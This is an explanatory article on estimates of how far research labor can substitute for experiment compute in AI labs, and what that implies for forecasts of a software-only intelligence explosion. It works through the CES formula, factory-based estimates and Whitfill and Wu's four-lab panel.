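# Estimates of how far research labor can replace experiment compute in AI research

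## What the elasticity of substitution measures

The two main inputs to AI research are the work of researchers and the computing power they use to run experiments. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how far more of one can make up for less of the other. John Hicks introduced the idea in 1932 for workers and machines in industry. Nobody knows the value of σ for AI laboratories, but a small group of economists and AI forecasters have tried to estimate it in the past few years.

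If a laboratory hired ten times as many researchers but could not get any more chips, its progress might hardly speed up, because machine learning ideas have to be tested on chips and the new staff would wait in the same queue as the old. But researchers can also use chips more efficiently. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that extra labor could go into choosing and designing experiments more carefully, with small runs to settle the details before a large one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, adds that staff could stop unpromising experiments early and optimize every layer of the software. The wait for chips and the more efficient use of them are surely both real effects. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how they balance out as the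 staff grows and the supply of chips stays fixed.

People are interested in this question mostly because AI systems might do the research. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researchers, all worked on it. Some forecasters expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems improve software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The laboratory with ten times the staff is a smaller version of that scenario, with human researchers.

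Real laboratories increase staff and compute together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* from the research institute Epoch AI. Because both inputs grow at similar rates, it is hard to see what either would have done alone. Estimates of σ therefore have to come from indirect evidence, which takes a fair amount of theory to interpret.

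### Experiment, training and inference compute

Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to try out ideas. Training compute goes into the final training runs of released models, and inference compute runs models after training, for customers or for the laboratory's own staff. The hiring question concerns experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu call research compute.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Its estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, over periods running into 2025, are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest of the spending at all three companies went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models, and other research work. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations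 than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, such as when jobs fail or people stop to debug.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharply defined, as the OpenAI figure shows. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute that the company was writing off over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year write-off and so counted the last item as $2 billion. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI pooled them into $5 billion of R&D compute and subtracted its own estimate of what the final runs cost. Research compute is less than training compute under OpenAI's labels, but Epoch AI's method implies that about nine-tenths of R&D compute went to something other than final runs. Anyone estimating σ has to make similar choices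 to get a figure for experiment compute in each year.

Training compute is also a poor proxy for experiment compute over time, because the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

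Inference compute causes a different confusion, because AI researchers run on it. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and needs c units of compute per copy. Total research labor is then

L = H + A·K_inf / c

where H is human labor, K_inf is inference compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, that is, how much capability a unit of compute yields with the methods known at the time. In this equation inference compute is a source of labor. Chips can therefore "substitute for researchers" in a sense quite separate from the one at issue here. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models exactly that process, in which a fixed stock of chips runs copies of an AI model that take over research tasks from people. Its σ describes how well one research task can stand in for another. It leaves experiments out of the model, while noting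 that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labor and so a bottleneck.

Company accounts may make it harder to separate research labor from experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Under the definitions above, that inference supplies labor, but OpenAI counts it as research compute.

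### The formula

Nearly everyone who works on the question starts from the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The compute share γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, so either one determines the other. Forethought uses ρ, while Whitfill and Wu use σ. For convenience, K and L are measured as multiples of the amounts the laboratory has today, so K, L and F all equal 1 today.

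At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and F is the smaller of K and L. Ten times the staff with the same chips would achieve no more than the original staff did. When σ is between 0 and 1 (ρ is negative), economists call the inputs gross complements. More labor always helps a little, but F approaches a ceiling set by the amount of compute.

At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would divide by zero, but its limit is the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). Effort then has no ceiling, and each doubling of labor multiplies it by the same factor. Above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes (ρ is positive), and labor alone can keep F above zero with no compute. Taken literally, that is hard to believe of machine learning, so a σ above 1 is better read as a description of the range of inputs observed.

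For the laboratory with ten times the staff, we set γ = 0.5. This assumes that labor and compute matter equally at today's mix and that neither is already a hard bottleneck.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. Since 10⁻¹ is 0.1, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and F is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. With σ = 1, F is the square root of 10, about 3.16. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.162 = 2.081, and squaring it gives an F of about 4.33. The same arithmetic gives the following results for other amounts of labor.

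| Research labor, with compute fixed | F at σ = 0.5 | F at σ = 1 | F at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |

In the column for σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in staff gives the laboratory nearly all the gains that extra labor can provide, and growing from ten to a hundred times the original staff adds almost nothing. The threshold at σ = 1 matters because a fixed stock of chips caps the research effort that any number of researchers, human or AI, can produce when σ is below 1, but not when it is 1 or higher.

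Progress does not necessarily speed up in proportion to research effort, F. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at the rate θ·A^φ·F^λ. Here θ is a constant, φ captures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as methods get better, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for people duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, the laboratory with F = 3.16 at first progresses 3.16 times as fast as before, but if λ is 0.5, it progresses only about 1.8 times as fast. In both cases σ affects the rate of progress through F, and a λ below 1 reduces the effect of any increase in F.

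The weight γ also affects the results considerably. With γ at two-thirds, ten times the labor gives an F of 1.43, 2.15 or 2.96 for σ of 0.5, 1 and 2, noticeably less than in the table. At any σ, a laboratory gains less from hiring when compute has a larger weight in its production.

L counts researchers of one standard quality. Whitfill and Wu list this among their simplifications, and Forethought considers it a serious drawback for the AI case, where the extra labor might be smarter or faster as well as more plentiful. Estimates based on headcounts do not measure the effect of smarter or faster labor.

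### Why a gain today says little about σ

σ is different from the output elasticity, though people often confuse them. The output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from one percent more of a single input with the other fixed. For labor at today's mix it is 1 − γ, whatever σ is, so the three laboratories in the first row of the table, with σ of 0.5, 1 and 2, all get about half a percent more effort from one percent more staff. With a hundred times the staff, the laboratory with σ of 0.5 doubles its effort, while the one with σ of 2 multiplies it by thirty.

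σ determines how the output elasticity changes as labor grows. After the tenfold expansion, one percent more labor adds 0.09% to output at σ = 0.5, still 0.5% at σ = 1, as before the expansion, and 0.76% at σ = 2. Substitutability has the same role in Cunningham and colleagues' model, where it controls how fast the benefit of more capable AI falls off as research runs short of experiment compute.

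Output elasticities are much easier to estimate than the elasticity of substitution because they can be inferred from spending. If a laboratory reaches a given level of effort at the lowest cost, the last dollar it spends on researchers adds as much as the last dollar it spends on chips, so the price of each input is proportional to what one more unit of it would add. If doubling all inputs also doubles effort, each input's share of the budget equals its output elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues prove this and use it throughout. They also point out that when laboratories do not optimize perfectly, the shares still reflect what the laboratory believes its inputs are worth.

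Ho and Whitfill apply the rule to leading laboratories. They guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending, and so put the output elasticity of compute at about 0.67. This is an estimate of γ in the CES formula if K and L are scaled to equal 1 at today's inputs. For their baseline case, they then use a Cobb-Douglas function, and so assume that σ = 1. They could not have estimated σ from the spending shares, because laboratories with σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 can have identical budgets this year.

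### How price changes reveal σ

Estimating σ from budgets requires observing how they respond to a change, and economists usually use a change in prices. Let w be the wage per unit of labor and r the price per unit of compute. The laboratory chooses K and L to minimize its cost, wL + rK, subject to reaching a target level of F.

At the cheapest mix, the ratio of the two prices equals the ratio of what one more unit of each input would add to F. Differentiating the CES formula gives γ·K^(ρ−1)·F^(1−ρ) for compute and (1 − γ)·L^(ρ−1)·F^(1−ρ) for labor. Divide the labor term by the compute term and F drops out:

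w/r = ((1 − γ)/γ) · (K/L)^(1−ρ)

Now move the γ terms to the other side, take logarithms, and use the fact that 1 − ρ equals 1/σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is constant if σ and γ are constant. The equation is then a straight line with slope σ, with the logarithm of relative prices on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of compute per researcher on the vertical axis. Whitfill and Wu fit this line to data from four laboratories. They can leave training compute and customer inference out of the cost problem because they model the laboratory as first choosing how much research effort it wants, along with its plans for training and serving models, and then buying that effort as cheaply as it can.

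The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a laboratory changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative price changes. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per researcher, while one whose researchers need chips in fixed amounts will keep nearly the same mix. If the price of compute halves and wages stay the same, compute per researcher rises 1.41-fold at σ = 0.5, doubles at σ = 1, and quadruples at σ = 2.

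Budget shares follow from the same equation. Multiplying K/L by r/w gives the ratio of compute spending to labor spending, which is proportional to w/r raised to the power σ − 1. If the price of compute halved, a laboratory that had spent half its research budget on compute would then spend about 41% on it if σ is 0.5, still half if σ is 1, and 67% if σ is 2. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) was an early use of this approach. Its main model assumes σ = 1 between compute and scientists, and as a check it derives the compute share of spending for a general σ and estimates σ from that.

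One laboratory in one year supplies one ratio of inputs and one ratio of prices, and any elasticity of substitution, σ, will fit that point if γ adjusts to match. Estimating σ therefore requires a change in relative prices, and that change has to be the main reason the input ratio shifts. If laboratories buy more compute per researcher because their models have grown and a useful experiment now takes more chips, the regression wrongly attributes that shift to the falling price of chips. The equation also fails when a laboratory cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price, because the price of compute, r, then understates what compute is worth to that laboratory.

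Using data from the same four laboratories, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at about 2.6 or about zero, depending on whether they account for the size of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### What different kinds of evidence measure

The estimating equation was designed for data on input choices, meaning what laboratories hire and buy. These data measure σ if the laboratory minimizes cost and relative prices change for reasons unrelated to its demand for inputs. A single year of spending data measures only an output elasticity.

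Experts' judgments instead measure a ratio of outputs. A researcher who says that ten times the staff would double the pace of progress has given one point on one of the table's curves, and deriving σ from it requires values of γ (and λ) from elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. These questions are sensible and easy to ask, but the second row of the table shows that doubling the staff raises effort by 33% to 46% across the whole range from σ = 0.5 to σ = 2. I doubt that many managers could tell those figures apart. A question about a hundredfold increase separates the curves very well, but nobody has ever worked in such a laboratory.

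Real data have a similar problem. Forethought notes that economists often estimate substitution from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and the curves barely differ over that range.

The formula also predicts how much research a laboratory gets done with few chips per researcher, which can be compared with outcomes where compute is scarce. With γ = 0.5, a laboratory with the same staff as a rival and a tenth of its experiment compute would produce 18% of the rival's research effort at σ = 0.5, 32% at σ = 1 and 43% at σ = 2. Chinese laboratories under export controls come closest to this situation. But they also learn from the leaders through publications, rumors and released models, and the formula has no term for borrowed ideas. A laboratory that keeps up on few chips may have found a way to replace experiments with researchers' thinking, or it may be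 reusing the results of a competitor's experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* questions whether borrowing can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

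## Estimates borrowed from manufacturing

Before anyone had data on AI laboratories, the debate over compute bottlenecks relied on an estimate from American factories. Early models of a software-only intelligence explosion left out σ because research labor was their only input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses such a model. Its main parameter, r, is roughly the percentage by which software eventually improves when research effort rises by one percent. If r is above 1, AI systems that do their own research make faster and faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. For the chess engine Stockfish, which had the best data, Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. It also warned that the model would overstate the case for acceleration if progress depends on experiments and better software does little to reduce the compute they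 need.

Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett developed that warning into an objection in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They thought it more plausible that research needs both thinking and experimental data, and that the two are complements to some degree. In that case, a software-driven acceleration would last only until laboratories needed more chips. They knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research, so they looked to the rest of the economy. For example, they cited a 2014 working paper in which the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, Erdil and Barnett wrote, the acceleration would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

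They did not show the calculation, but we can check the result with the CES formula. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches γ^(1/ρ). With σ at 0.7 and γ at 0.5, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5.0, so no amount of labor could raise research effort to more than five times today's level. But this ceiling only limits speed, so research at five times today's effort could still eventually produce more than a tenfold gain.

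The claim is better stated as one about when progress stops accelerating. With a fixed stock of chips, a 1% gain in efficiency provides 1% more AI labor, which speeds up progress only if r times the output elasticity of labor is above 1. With σ at 0.7, labor's output elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 after labor has grown tenfold. Progress would still be accelerating at that point only if r were above about 3.7, which is more than four times the Stockfish estimate.

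The Epoch AI essay also offers some evidence from research itself. Among the kinds of software Erdil and Barnett compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Programming libraries and AI coding tools have also automated much of researchers' work without an explosion of discoveries. Erdil and Barnett admit that the matching growth rates cannot be used to determine how strongly the inputs complement each other, and that the history of automation is not direct evidence about experiments. They call all this evidence low-quality and do not rule out a σ of 1 or more.

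### Substitution in US factories

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, the published version of the working paper, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has declined slightly since 1970. Capital here means buildings and equipment.

National statistics alone cannot show how easily firms can replace workers with machines. When wages rise and firms buy more machines per worker, they may be responding to the wages or adopting new machines that would have replaced workers anyway. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time cannot separate the two explanations.

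Oberfield and Raval used differences in local wages instead. They compared plants across commuting zones, which are groups of US counties within which many people travel to work, and adjusted wages for education, experience and demographics. They assumed that capital costs the same everywhere in a given year. If plants minimize costs, the slope of log(rK/wL) against the log of the local wage is then σ − 1, where rK/wL is capital spending divided by labor spending. If σ is 0.4, a plant in an area with 10% higher wages uses about 4% more capital per unit of labor, but spends about 6% less on capital per dollar of labor spending. The data cover more than 180,000 plants in each census year. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, used this method to estimate a plant-level elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval's paper builds on his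 estimates.

An area might have high wages because its plants use unusual technology or employ unusually skilled people, which would bias the estimate towards 1. To guard against this, the economists also predicted local wages from conditions that affect the supply of workers. They used climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, and the growth of local employers outside manufacturing. The estimates based on these predicted wages ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

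A whole sector can substitute more easily than any of its plants. When wages rise, plants that rely on machinery gain a cost advantage and customers shift towards their products, so the sector uses less labor even if no plant changes its methods. In the simplest version of the model,

σ_agg = (1 − χ)σ + χε

where σ is the plant-level elasticity, ε is the elasticity of demand for a plant's products, and χ (chi) runs from 0, when all plants use capital equally intensively, to 1, when each uses only capital or only labor. The full model also includes purchased materials, which brings the demand term down to an average of 2.9 in 1987. In that year χ averaged about 0.1 within industries and the plant-level elasticity was 0.43. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, which matches the industry average that Oberfield and Raval report.

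Shifts between industries raise the 1987 figure for all manufacturing to 0.72, and by 2007 it had fallen to 0.54. When plants can open and close in the model, the lower and upper bounds average 0.35 and 0.65. The 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used is therefore at the top of the range, and their objection would be stronger with a value nearer the middle. Lowering σ from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the ceiling on research effort from 5.0 to 2.8.

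### Davidson's case for a higher value

Tom Davidson replied to the objection in Forethought's 2025 note on compute bottlenecks. He had co-written Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which lists fixed compute as one of two major obstacles but sets ρ to 0. In the note he said 0 was probably a bit too high and put ρ between −0.2 and 0, so σ between 0.83 and 1. A ρ of −0.2 would cap progress at roughly 30 times today's pace. He had heard that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15.

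Some of his reasons only make the factory estimates less reliable. He is right that these estimates suffer from confounding and bad measurement, but such errors could hide a lower σ as easily as a higher one. Oberfield and Raval worried about bias from local technology that varies with wages, which would have pushed their figure up. Some estimates are higher, such as the 1.25 that Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found from differences in capital prices across countries.

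Davidson also argues that most estimates describe the short run, while over long periods economies behave as if σ were 1. He borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that new workers at first have to share the existing equipment, but firms later invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Fast AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

Oberfield and Raval's results partly support him. When they followed individual plants over time, they estimated an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. They also model innovation that responds to prices, which moves σ closer to 1 but never above it. But their main estimates are already long-run, because wage gaps between areas barely changed from 1990 to 2000. Reorganizing a laboratory may also take compute, because researchers who want to replace large experiments with small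 ones have to run some large ones to check whether the small ones predicted their results.

Davidson notes that unlimited AI researchers could in principle replace experiment compute entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He concedes that this is not feasible in practice. AI researchers also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would surely take far more compute than running the experiment.

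Davidson's complaint about extrapolation is the hardest to answer, since a software-only explosion could multiply research labor by many thousands, far outside the twofold range behind most estimates. Oberfield and Raval define their aggregate elasticity as the response to a small change in prices and do not propose a formula for the sector's total output. The ceiling of 5.0 applies only if σ stays at 0.7 however much the mix of labor and compute changes. Davidson's own range has the same problem, since it applies one value of ρ across many orders of magnitude. The true σ could rise as researchers invent ways around experiments, or fall once they have used up the easy savings.

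Davidson also expects smarter and faster researchers to run into bottlenecks less, and headcounts don't measure these advantages. A defender of the low estimates could count one brilliant researcher as several ordinary ones, in which case extra talent would hit the same limit as extra staff. Better researchers could raise that limit only by learning more from each experiment, which has the same effect as giving them more compute. They probably would learn more, at least up to a point, but this makes compute more productive without making it easier to replace, so an estimate of σ alone would not capture it.

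Davidson next treats the number of experiments, rather than compute, as the scarce input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that a fixed supply of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

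That history is suggestive, but the number of researchers grew over the same period, and individual laboratories may have kept running large experiments by spending more. The choice between total compute and near-frontier experiments matters a great deal in practice, because it accounts for the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

Davidson gives more weight to his direct judgments about the limit on the pace of research, which σ was supposed to be used to estimate. Even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, he finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and a limit below 30 times somewhat implausible. He adds that most of the ways to save compute in research have no clear counterpart in a washing-machine factory, but he accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a lower limit. The conversion to ρ also depends on γ, which Davidson sets at 0.5. If the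 compute share is two-thirds, a ρ of −0.2 limits research effort to 7.6 times today's level, and a limit of 30 times requires a ρ of about −0.12.

Finally, he points out that AI research can advance by several routes, and that a laboratory needs only one that does not depend heavily on compute. In the formula for combining factories, if each research project is treated as a plant with an elasticity of 0.4, and projects can substitute for one another with an elasticity of 3, the laboratory's overall σ reaches 1 when χ is 0.23. In manufacturing χ is below 0.2 in every industry, but it could be higher in AI research, because projects may well differ more in their use of compute than factories do in their use of machines. The weakest assumption is the elasticity of 3, since a better way to prompt a model may be a poor substitute for a better way to train one, and the routes that need little compute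 may run out of easy gains first.

In Forethought's note, Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. The values of ρ in his range give diverging predictions sooner than he says. He says the predictions stay similar until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but with γ at 0.5, ten times the labor gives an F of 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0, and a thousand times the labor gives 10 and 32. He puts a 10–40% chance on a software explosion despite the bottlenecks, which he defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

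### What would justify the transfer

Oberfield and Raval's work is a good reason not to assume that σ is 1 just because the Cobb-Douglas function is convenient. Raval found large and lasting differences between plants in capital's share of costs, which do not fit that function. Their work is a much weaker reason to choose 0.7 for AI research. A factory worker cannot stamp a panel without a press, but AI researchers use chips to get information, and they can sometimes get the same information from a smaller run or a better theory. That suggests a higher σ for research, but some questions about large models may be answerable only by training one, which would keep σ low.

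A forecaster who wanted to apply the factory estimate of σ to AI research would need evidence that σ is similar across very different activities. There is some evidence of this within manufacturing, where most of the plant-level estimates by industry for 1987 lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Researchers could also estimate substitution between scientists and equipment in other experimental fields, such as drug discovery or chip design, taking the same care over prices. If those estimates also clustered around 0.6, that would be a reasonable starting point for AI. They would still be weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in labor unless some of the laboratories had vastly more researchers per unit of equipment than others.

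## The four-lab panel with total research compute as the input

Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in AI laboratories themselves. They built a panel, which is a dataset that follows the same organizations from year to year. It covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Each observation is one laboratory in one year. When they treat all of a laboratory's experiment compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, far above the factory estimates. (When they measure compute relative to the largest models, they get a value near zero.)

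If σ is 2.58, labs can easily replace researchers with chips, and a fixed stock of chips does not cap research effort. But labs publish very little about their inputs, so the estimate depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu filled in the missing data.

### Building the panel

The estimating equation needs four numbers for each laboratory and year: the size of the research staff, their wage, the amount of experiment compute and its price.

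Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company. PitchBook does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so the panel counts all staff. This does not bias the estimate if researchers make up a constant share of each lab's staff.

The best wage data come from financial statements. Dividing total staff spending by headcount gives 13 observations of the average wage, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu estimated a research scientist's salary from job postings, news reports and salary websites, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. So OpenAI's wage series switches after 2018 from an average across all staff to an estimate for research scientists.

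Whitfill and Wu measured the price of compute using Epoch AI's data on what cloud companies charge to rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI work. They matched each laboratory with its cloud provider and the chips it was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and the H100 in 2024. They then calculated the rent per calculation, so a newer chip could cost more per hour but still count as cheaper. They note that Nvidia's dominance makes the market less than competitive, but for laboratories that buy chips outright, they cite an Epoch AI analysis that found similar prices for renting and owning.

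Whitfill and Wu call experiment compute the coarsest of their variables. For each year, they added up the training compute of all of a laboratory's models in Epoch AI's database. If a laboratory released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's figure. They then assumed that experiment compute was a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

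The ratio of one-third looks very low next to Denain and Wu's estimates, which imply that for each dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. But the size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ, because the regression uses logarithms, and dividing training compute by 3 only subtracts a constant from its logarithm. If Whitfill and Wu had multiplied training compute by 9.4 instead, they would still have estimated σ at 2.58.

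The bigger problem is that the panel uses a constant ratio of experiment compute to training compute. It therefore has no independent information about how experiment compute grew, and the regression in effect compares prices with training compute per employee. If a laboratory used ten times as much compute to train a model but ran the same experiments as before, the panel would record ten times as much experiment compute.

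### The estimate and the pattern behind it

Whitfill and Wu fit the equation

ln(K_it / H_it) = α_i + σ ln(w_it / r_it) + error

where i is the laboratory, t is the year, K is experiment compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The term α_i, called a firm fixed effect, is a separate constant for each laboratory. It absorbs any difference between laboratories that stays the same over time, such as a larger share of researchers among the staff. The estimate of σ therefore comes from changes within each laboratory, and a permanent gap in compute per employee between DeepSeek and OpenAI does not affect it.

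The estimate of 2.58 has two standard errors. The first, 0.34, allows for correlation between observations from the same laboratory. The second, 0.66, also allows for errors in the data. Whitfill and Wu calculated it by adding random errors to each variable, sized by their judgment of how wrong the data might be, and repeating the estimation. With the larger standard error, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, although four laboratories are too few to make such an interval reliable.

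In the data behind the estimate, calculations became much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. With σ at 2.58, each doubling of the wage relative to the price of compute goes with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. If wages stay the same, a doubling means each calculation costs half as much, so compute spending triples relative to staff spending. A laboratory that initially spent 25% of its research budget on compute would spend 50% after one doubling and 75% after two. With the factory value of 0.7, compute per employee would rise only 1.6-fold after the first doubling, and the compute share of the budget would fall from 25% to 21%.

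Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates that are consistent with the rise in compute per employee. The field's training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while Whitfill and Wu's headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. If the two labs' training compute grew at the same rate as the field's, their training compute per employee grew 1.3- to 2.5-fold a year.

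Cheaper chips may not be the main reason. Laboratories also trained larger models because these turned out to work better, and they would probably have done some of that at constant prices. Whitfill and Wu list as a limitation that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

### Robustness checks

Whitfill and Wu repeated the regression on parts of the panel and with a different price for compute.

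| Version | Observations | σ | Clustered standard error | Monte Carlo standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 27 | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The years the paper lists for each laboratory add up to 25 observations, not 27, and the paper does not explain the difference. DeepMind's 11 observations match the years listed for it, so the two extra ones must come from other laboratories.

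The equation measures research labor by human headcount alone, which assumes that AI systems contributed nothing. Whitfill and Wu consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Leaving out 2024 as a check hardly changes the estimate.

The DeepMind check is also somewhat reassuring. DeepMind's wages come from its accounts in every year but the last, so the guesses about pay at the other laboratories cannot explain why σ is above 1. But the check has only 11 yearly data points, from a decade in which chips kept getting cheaper and models kept growing.

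The estimate from 2020 onward is the most relevant to forecasts because it covers the period of large language models, but it is also the least conclusive. It is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which puts it less than one standard error above 1 and only slightly more than one above the factory value of 0.7. The more conclusive result for the full panel therefore depends on the 11 observations from before 2020, which must come from DeepMind and OpenAI before either sold access to large language models. Perhaps σ fell as the laboratories grew, in which case an average over the decade overstates today's value, but the gap between 2.58 and 1.49 could also be noise.

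Whitfill and Wu mention several other checks without reporting the results, including one on data from 2022 onward and others that calculate wages or research compute differently. They do report an estimate of 2.77 from a version that uses local wages to predict what laboratories pay.

### The estimate below 1

With the adjusted compute price, σ falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, with compute and labor as substitutes whenever total compute is the input. This check is an exception, because a σ of 0.89 makes them complements, although it is only about one standard error below 1. They probably wrote that sentence before adding this check.

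The paper says only that the check changes how compute prices are calculated. The figure almost certainly comes from a calculation Whitfill and Wu made in response to comments on that earlier draft. A reader had pointed out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the effective price of research compute falls faster than rental rates do. They agreed. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles every eight months, adjusted the price of compute to match, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. Both numbers match the table.

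The adjustment lowers the estimate because it makes the price of compute appear to fall much more, while the recorded rise in compute per employee stays the same. Each percentage point of price decline then corresponds to a smaller rise in compute per employee.

But the adjustment seems to be incomplete. If better algorithms make each calculation worth more to researchers, the effective amount of compute is AK and its effective price is r/A. Minimizing cost then gives

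ln(AK/H) = σ ln(wA/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

and A appears on both sides. The check apparently changed only the price on the right. It compared the price of *effective* compute with the amount of *raw* compute, and that makes σ look too low.

The published coefficients allow a rough correction if we assume that wages, rents and algorithms all followed steady trends. If the wage doubles relative to the price of raw compute, raw compute per employee rises sixfold, as in the main estimate. The incomplete adjustment gives 0.89 if this sixfold rise is set against a 7.4-fold rise in the wage relative to the price of effective compute, which requires algorithmic efficiency to rise about 3.7-fold over the same period. But effective compute per employee then rises by 6 × 3.7, or about 22-fold, and setting that against the 7.4-fold price change gives a σ of about 1.5.

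The real data are not this smooth, so 1.5 is only approximate. On steady trends, the complete adjustment always gives a weighted average of 2.58 and 1. Faster algorithmic progress moves this average closer to 1 but never below it. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all improvements together. The same arithmetic gives a σ of about 1.9 for the slowest estimate and 1.3 for the fastest.

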